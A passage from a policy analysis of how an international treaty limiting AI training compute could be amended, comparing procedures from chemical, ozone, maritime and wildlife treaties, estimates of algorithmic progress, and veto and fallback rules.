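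Finke would impose the limit first and write the conditions for raising it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, because governments would probably not let an expert body decide alone. If five years weren't enough, the parties could agree to a two-year extension or end the agreement. If unanimity looked unlikely, a chosen group of parties could decide for the rest.

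Under the MIRI draft, deadlock leaves the existing limit in place permanently. Finke's plan instead requires agreement to extend the limit, so deadlock after five years apparently ends it. A government that wanted to resume large training runs would only have to refuse every proposal and wait. But a government that fears being locked into a permanent ban may be much more willing to sign.

A party could also withdraw from Finke's agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips, it might be able to build one that quickly, and members would want to be free to respond. The short notice would also help a member that simply wanted to race ahead.

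### What experts said about setting thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of experts in government, business, universities and civil society. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy group, invited 379 people between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

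Survey participants rejected having either AI companies or governments set thresholds alone, and generally wanted several groups to be involved. Having companies alone set them averaged −1.43, the lowest score in the survey. Letting companies do it for now and governments later scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Participants also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56).

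The survey had no question about who should update a threshold once it exists. Its last question was about how thresholds should change as AI becomes more capable, but the statements under it covered matters such as stricter limits and standard ways of checking them. Participants did want thresholds to be "future-proof" (+1.47), which could mean either a number that rarely needs changing or a procedure that makes it easy to change. Their support for several groups setting thresholds is weak evidence that they would want the same groups to approve every revision, since that might be very slow.

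Compute thresholds divided the participants more than anything else in the survey. Those in the private sector leaned slightly against using them to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (+0.79). In a parallel public consultation, 14 of the 45 participants raised the concern that compute numbers quickly go out of date.

The survey is a weak guide to opinion in China because about 61% of the participants who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France. This matters because the MIRI draft requires China's agreement for every lasting change. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea.

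## Which procedure would suit AI thresholds

A compute limit weakens even if nobody changes it, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from fewer operations. How far it weakens depends on how quickly they learn and how long the treaty's parties take to update the limit.

### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

Recent estimates disagree widely on how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests and found that it falls about sixfold a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about twentyfold over the following year, despite the figure in its title. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence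 Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5.

| Source | Yearly fall | Range | What the figure mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Training compute of the leading models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | All training compute, including later rounds |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | The least training compute anyone has used to match an existing ability |

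An older figure of threefold a year, from models released between 2012 and 2023, is still common in policy papers.

It is also unclear whether any of these rates would continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If progress depends on scale like this, a cap would slow it. But the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the limit in the MIRI draft.

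There are also reasons to expect faster progress. Developers under a cap could train small models on the output of existing larger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. AI systems might also take over much of the research, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. In Tadepalli's model, software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips in 49% of simulations, although he stresses that this is not a probability.

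None of these rates is reliable enough to write into a treaty, but they are good enough for comparing delays.

### What each delay costs

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls over d days by

r<sup>d/365</sup>.

The novichok entries took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold a year, it would fall in that time by a factor of 3<sup>600/365</sup>, or about 6. An ability that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when a state made the proposal would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the time the change became binding. If the compute fell sixfold a year, the factor would be 19.

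| Procedure and example | Time | At 3× a year | At 6× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express acceptance, larger IMO Council | 9 years from adoption | 20,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Maritime tacit acceptance, shortest case | 22 months from circulation | 7.5 | 27 | 68 |
| Chemical weapons schedules, novichok | 600 days from proposal | 6.1 | 19 | 44 |
| Yearly consensus, computer limit of 2021 | 15 months from agreement | 3.9 | 9.4 | 18 |
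| Ozone adjustment, HCFCs | About 14 months from circulation | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15 |
| Chemical weapons schedules, no objection | 360 days from proposal | 3.0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote with opt-out, whitetip shark | 251 days from deadline for proposals | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Emergency order in the MIRI draft | Binds at once, then 30 days for approval | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

The top row is only illustrative, since trends of this kind are unlikely to last nine years. The shark's row also looks better than it should, because the CITES conference meets only about every three years, and a proposal that just misses a meeting has to wait for the next one or be handled by post.

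Drafters could allow for a delay by setting a lower initial limit. If they expected a sixfold change before the first revision, they could start at a sixth of the number they wanted. But they would need to know the rate of change. Over 600 days, Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 a year becomes a factor of between 3 and about 620, which no sensible safety margin could cover. Over 30 days, the same range gives a factor of 1.06 to 1.4. A fast procedure is therefore useful partly because it doesn't need a good forecast.

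The first threshold would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the draft. With a threefold to sixfold change each year, that delay alone would put the threshold off by a factor of 3 to 36.

### Consent from each government

Express acceptance took nine years in the table because 107 acceptances had to be collected. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two. If their legislatures had approved a range in advance, both governments could accept a new number within weeks, and each would then have publicly promised to enforce that number on its own companies.

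There is a strong case for asking governments because a new limit can shift power between them. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead comes entirely from better methods, and methods improve threefold a year, an American developer could match a Chinese run that used 1.9 times as much compute. Cutting a common limit would leave that advantage in place. If the lead instead comes from having more chips, a common limit would largely remove it. Each government would work this out before agreeing to any number, and neither is likely to let its silence count as consent.

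For two states, yearly consensus works much like express acceptance, except that both must review the number on a fixed date. The number would be out of date by a factor of 3 to 6 by the next annual meeting, or 1.7 to 2.4 if they met twice a year. Consensus suits the rules for counting operations particularly well, because neither side gains from an inspection regime in which the two count differently. It suits tightening a limit less well, since Wassenaar's members regularly agreed on computer thresholds but only ever raised them.

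The case for express acceptance is much weaker in a treaty with a hundred states. Most of them would have no large training runs to give up, so their slow paperwork would delay a limit without protecting their interests.

### Silence, and objections weighted by compute

Maritime tacit acceptance solves that problem, because states with little at stake can accept an amendment by doing nothing. The procedure's 22 months could also be shortened. Allowing 30 days for circulation, 60 for objections and 30 before entry into force would take 120 days in total. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of only 1.4 if it falls threefold a year, or 1.8 if it falls sixfold.

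The harder question is who could block a change. The shipping conventions let parties with half of the world's tonnage do so, and the obvious equivalent for AI would be half of the world's AI compute. No current estimate of each country's share was found, but figures for companies show the problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that five hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, own over two thirds of the total, and all five are presumably American. If compute counted towards its owner's country, the United States could block any change alone, but all other countries together could not block one.

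The result might be the same if compute were counted in the country where it is located. The United States would still have over half unless the five companies keep more than a quarter of their chips abroad. The Gulf states or Malaysia could gain weight by hosting American data centres, much as Liberia and Panama do by registering foreign ships.

China would have no veto of its own under either version, though it could still try to persuade a third of the parties to object with it. It would be very unlikely to join on those terms. A lower blocking share, such as 10%, might give China a veto but could also give one to a small group of states with rented data centres.

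The weights would also become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A country that started that year with 20% of the total and built nothing would end it with less than 8%. Measured by the capacity to run AI agents, growth was 4.6-fold, so governments would argue about which measure to use as well as how much capacity each country has.

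The worst feature of the rule is that it would give states more power for buying more chips, under an agreement meant to restrain AI. It would encourage states to declare their chips, since hidden ones would not count, but inspectors need those declarations anyway. If negotiators want the United States and China to have vetoes, it would be simpler to name the two countries as veto holders in the agreement.

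### Opt-outs and binding majorities

A right to opt out would make it easier to agree on an AI treaty in the first place, because a government could join knowing that the others can't impose a threshold on it. If the threshold only determines which projects auditors examine, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, one state's opt-out does limited harm, because other states can refuse to admit its unaudited models.

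An opt-out would do more damage to an AI ban than to a wildlife treaty. If one country keeps catching sharks, the others still get most of the benefit of their restraint, but a single dangerous model could harm everyone. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. By these rough guesses, an agreement to lower a limit would gain only months if China opted out. Even a temporary exemption would do a lot of damage, since at threefold a year, the 24 months Indonesia got in the wildlife treaty would amount to a factor of 9.

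The chemical weapons procedure avoids this by binding all parties, and its deadlines can be adjusted. If the council, the objection period and a special online conference each had 20 days, a contested change would take 60 days, and the delay would mean losing a factor of 1.2 to 1.3.

The chemical treaty's ban applies to unlisted chemicals, so an outdated list does limited damage. Article I of the MIRI draft similarly forbids work that materially advances towards superintelligence, but this ban would be harder to apply. Inspectors who find nerve agent in an artillery shell can recognise it as a chemical weapon. A training run just under the limit could be a step towards superintelligence or towards a better translation service, and the developer may not know which. An AI treaty would therefore depend on its numerical thresholds more than the chemical treaty depends on its schedules.

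The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure usefully limits what a majority can do, since at worst the majority can phase out an already listed gas early. A compute limit has no such built-in safeguard, because a majority could cut it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> and stop nearly all training. Drafters could add one by allowing adjustments of at most a factor of ten a year and requiring express acceptance for larger changes. They could also adapt the double majority by requiring agreement from most of the states with large chip stocks and most of the others.

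No voting rule settles what happens when a great power is outvoted. Parties to the ozone treaty could threaten outsiders with a trade ban, and the MIRI draft would similarly deny chips to states outside it. Denying chips would work against most countries but less well against China, which makes its own, or the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. If a majority outvoted either country, it would probably have to choose between compromising and having a limit that the country ignored.

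### A limit that moves by itself

A pre-agreed schedule avoids some of this, because the states settle the future numbers when they sign. Suppose a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP falls threefold every year unless the parties vote to stop it. It would be 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year, 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two and 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three. A legislature could read all these numbers before approving the treaty, which answers much of the objection to advance consent. Developers could plan around them, and a government that wanted to delay the next cut would have to find enough votes. The 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled its 50% cut in CFCs in the same way.

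The weakness is that the schedule may not match how fast the compute needed for an ability actually falls. If it falls sixfold a year, a limit that falls threefold a year still lets effective training scale double annually, which is an eightfold rise in three years. If it falls only 1.5-fold a year, near the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the limit would be eight times too strict after three years.

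A formula based on measured progress would move the dispute to how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues first estimated how much extra ability comes from extra compute alone by comparing models within a single family. Using Meta's Llama 2 models gave a yearly fall of 4×, which would reduce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> after a year. Using Llama 3.1 gave 20×, which would reduce it to 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. MIRI got 60× from a weighted average of its trend lines and 16× from their median. A technical committee could have good reasons for using any of these methods, and its choice would decide which training runs were legal.

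The simple formula that Erben and colleagues describe, a tenth of the largest known training run, would not work for a ban either. Once a treaty prohibits runs above the limit, no new run can be larger than the limit. If the formula were based only on new runs, the limit would fall at least tenfold at every update.

A falling limit eventually reaches a level that inspectors can't enforce. A limit that falls threefold a year drops from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a little over four years, and one that falls sixfold a year does so in about two and a half. Sixteen H100 chips can complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, and the MIRI draft lets owners keep that many outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find but that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. No amendment procedure can keep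 a compute limit useful for much longer than these few years unless restrictions on research slow the decline, which is why the draft restricts research.

A schedule also can't account for a breakthrough in advance. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms tend to arrive suddenly, so a yearly average rate of progress may reflect several months of little change followed by a jump. A treaty that relied on scheduled cuts would still need an emergency power.

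### What happens after a veto

The MIRI draft's emergency power has by far the lowest cost in the table, but its fallback rule is a problem. The looser limit returns if the American or Chinese government refuses a tighter one or fails to answer within thirty days. A company with a thousand H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed could then complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about six days.

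Reverting to the old threshold does less damage in some cases than in others. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would still need approval from both countries' inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. So if China vetoed lowering the ban threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, American inspectors could still refuse new runs between those two levels one at a time.

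There is no such protection below 10<sup>22</sup>. If small runs became dangerous and the Director-General lowered the approval threshold to 10<sup>21</sup>, a veto would mean that runs between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> again needed no report or approval. Emergency changes to the size of permitted chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research would lapse in the same way.

Reversing the fallback rule would change who gains from deadlock.

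| Answers within 30 days | MIRI draft | If an order ends only when one government vetoes it | If an order ends only when both veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | New limit stays | New limit stays | New limit stays |
| Neither answers | Old limit returns | New limit stays | New limit stays |
| One approves, one is silent | Old limit returns | New limit stays | New limit stays |
| One approves, one vetoes | Old limit returns | Old limit returns | New limit stays |
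| Both veto | Old limit returns | Old limit returns | Old limit returns |

The procedure in the last column gives the most protection against a looser limit, but neither government would be likely to sign a treaty that used it, because the Director-General and one government could overrule the other. For example, a Director-General who favoured the United States could tighten the limits that hurt China, one order at a time, and China alone could not remove the Director-General.

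Keeping the order in force unless a government objects is a much easier change to accept. Each government keeps its full veto but has to use it openly, so it can't as easily blame the decision on a busy ministry. Drafters could go a little further and keep a vetoed order in force for, say, 180 days while experts from both countries examined the evidence. A mistaken order would then stop legitimate training for half a year, so this would be tolerable only if the Director-General couldn't issue the same order again without new evidence.

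### Different rules for tightening and loosening

These fallback rules reflect that setting a limit too loosely is harder to correct than setting it too strictly. If a limit is too strict, people lose the benefits of models that developers didn't train, but the parties can raise the limit later. If it is too loose, someone may train a dangerous model and others may copy it, and no later vote can undo that. This is a good reason to require fewer states' votes to tighten a limit than to loosen it.

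The MIRI draft doesn't do this, because either government can veto a lasting change in either direction. A better rule for the same two governments would let a tighter limit stand when they disagree and require both to agree to a looser one. But at least one of them may refuse that rule, as the last column of the table showed.

The main objection is that the limit could only ever get stricter, as the wildlife treaty's lists largely have. A government that expects every cut to be permanent will fight each one harder or stay out of the treaty. Finke's five-year term might reassure such governments, but a state that wanted looser limits could wait for the term to expire. Drafters could instead keep the limit in force and require a vote at fixed intervals on whether to raise it, after experts report on safety research and on how well society is coping with AI.

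Separate rules for tightening and loosening also need a definition of loosening, because a change in how operations are counted can loosen a limit without changing the number. The MIRI draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation. If the parties decided to count each as half, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would allow 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> of them. It is probably safest to define a change as loosening if it would permit any training run that the old text banned. A reform that permitted some runs and banned others would then need the larger majority, which is inconvenient but makes the rule hard to evade.

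### When the limit is a test

With a capability threshold, the parties would have to update the tests as well as the pass mark, and decide what a result means. Finke describes an AI system whose developers paid testers to find an input that would make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. Nobody succeeded in about 3,000 hours of trying. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The system would have passed the first test and failed the second under a rule that required it to resist such attacks.

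A standing panel of testers is better placed to settle such questions than delegates who vote on a figure once a year. The chemical weapons procedure is the closest model. The panel could recommend new tasks, and its recommendations would take effect unless a state objected. Governments should still set the pass mark, since that means deciding how much danger to accept. Individual results should be open to appeal before different testers, with a rule on whether the developer may continue during the appeal.

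Tests also become too easy. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months. Their method offers a way to replace one without moving the limit by accident. It places models and tests on a common scale and predicts a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose the limit is a score of 50% on a test with a difficulty of 2.6, so that it corresponds to an ability of 2.6. On a new test with a difficulty of 3.6 and an α of 2, a model of that ability would score 1 / (1 + e<sup>2</sup>), or about 12%. The parties could replace the old test and set the new pass mark at 12% without making the limit looser or stricter.

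A single scale is a crude measure of danger, however. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than expected from their overall ability, and worse at a test involving images. A model could fall below a general threshold and still be unusually good at breaking into computers. A treaty would need a separate scale for each danger, with enough test results to fit each one. Governments may not want to share results on weapons.

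### Matching procedures to two kinds of agreement

No single procedure does well on all of these tests, so a workable agreement would probably combine several.

| Change | Agreement between the United States and China | Broad treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties and Council seats | Express acceptance by both | Express acceptance |
| Routine cuts in the compute limit | Yearly schedule that continues unless both stop it | Yearly schedule that continues unless two thirds stop it |
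| Urgent cuts | Immediate order that ends if either vetoes it | Immediate order that ends unless two thirds confirm it within 60 days |
| A higher compute limit | Consent of both after an expert report | Three quarters of the parties, including both powers |
| Rules for counting compute | Yearly consensus | Tacit acceptance with a short deadline |
| Tasks in capability tests | Joint panel, subject to either's veto | Council recommendation that stands unless a state objects |

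For the United States and China, the schedule matters most. Each would expressly accept the whole sequence of cuts at the start, so the limit would keep falling even if they later disagreed. Each would have a veto over urgent cuts, because neither would let the other and an international official stop its training indefinitely. The arrangement would fail if a breakthrough made the schedule far too slow and one government thought it could win by vetoing an urgent cut.

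Whether this structure is worth the trouble depends on the rate of progress. If compute needs under a cap fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the total fall during even a 600-day procedure would be a factor of 2, and two yearly meetings with no schedule would probably be enough. If they fell twentyfold a year, the total over the same 600 days would be a factor of about 140, and the agreement would depend mostly on emergency orders and research controls. Laboratories in both countries could measure the rate by training small models to the same test scores every six months. The two governments could also practise answering emergency notices before either accepted a binding limit, to find out whether thirty days is realistic.

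A broad treaty has more members that might refuse a change, so it needs more protection against a single refusal, which is why opt-outs aren't in the table. Short-lived opt-outs could still be useful for reporting duties. The two-thirds votes would bind the minority, so the treaty would also need an incentive to comply, like the ozone fund. Access to the best existing models, or to chips in monitored data centres, might provide that incentive.

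The choice between a two-country agreement and a broad treaty depends largely on how many countries could train a dangerous model. If only American and Chinese companies could do so for several years, involving a hundred governments instead of two would mostly slow the response. The case for a broad treaty grows stronger as the compute needed falls, because middle-sized countries could then manage training runs that once required a national champion's data centre. If evidence showed developers elsewhere closing the gap in less than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect, that would favour starting the broad negotiation early, even if the United States and China had already agreed on a limit.
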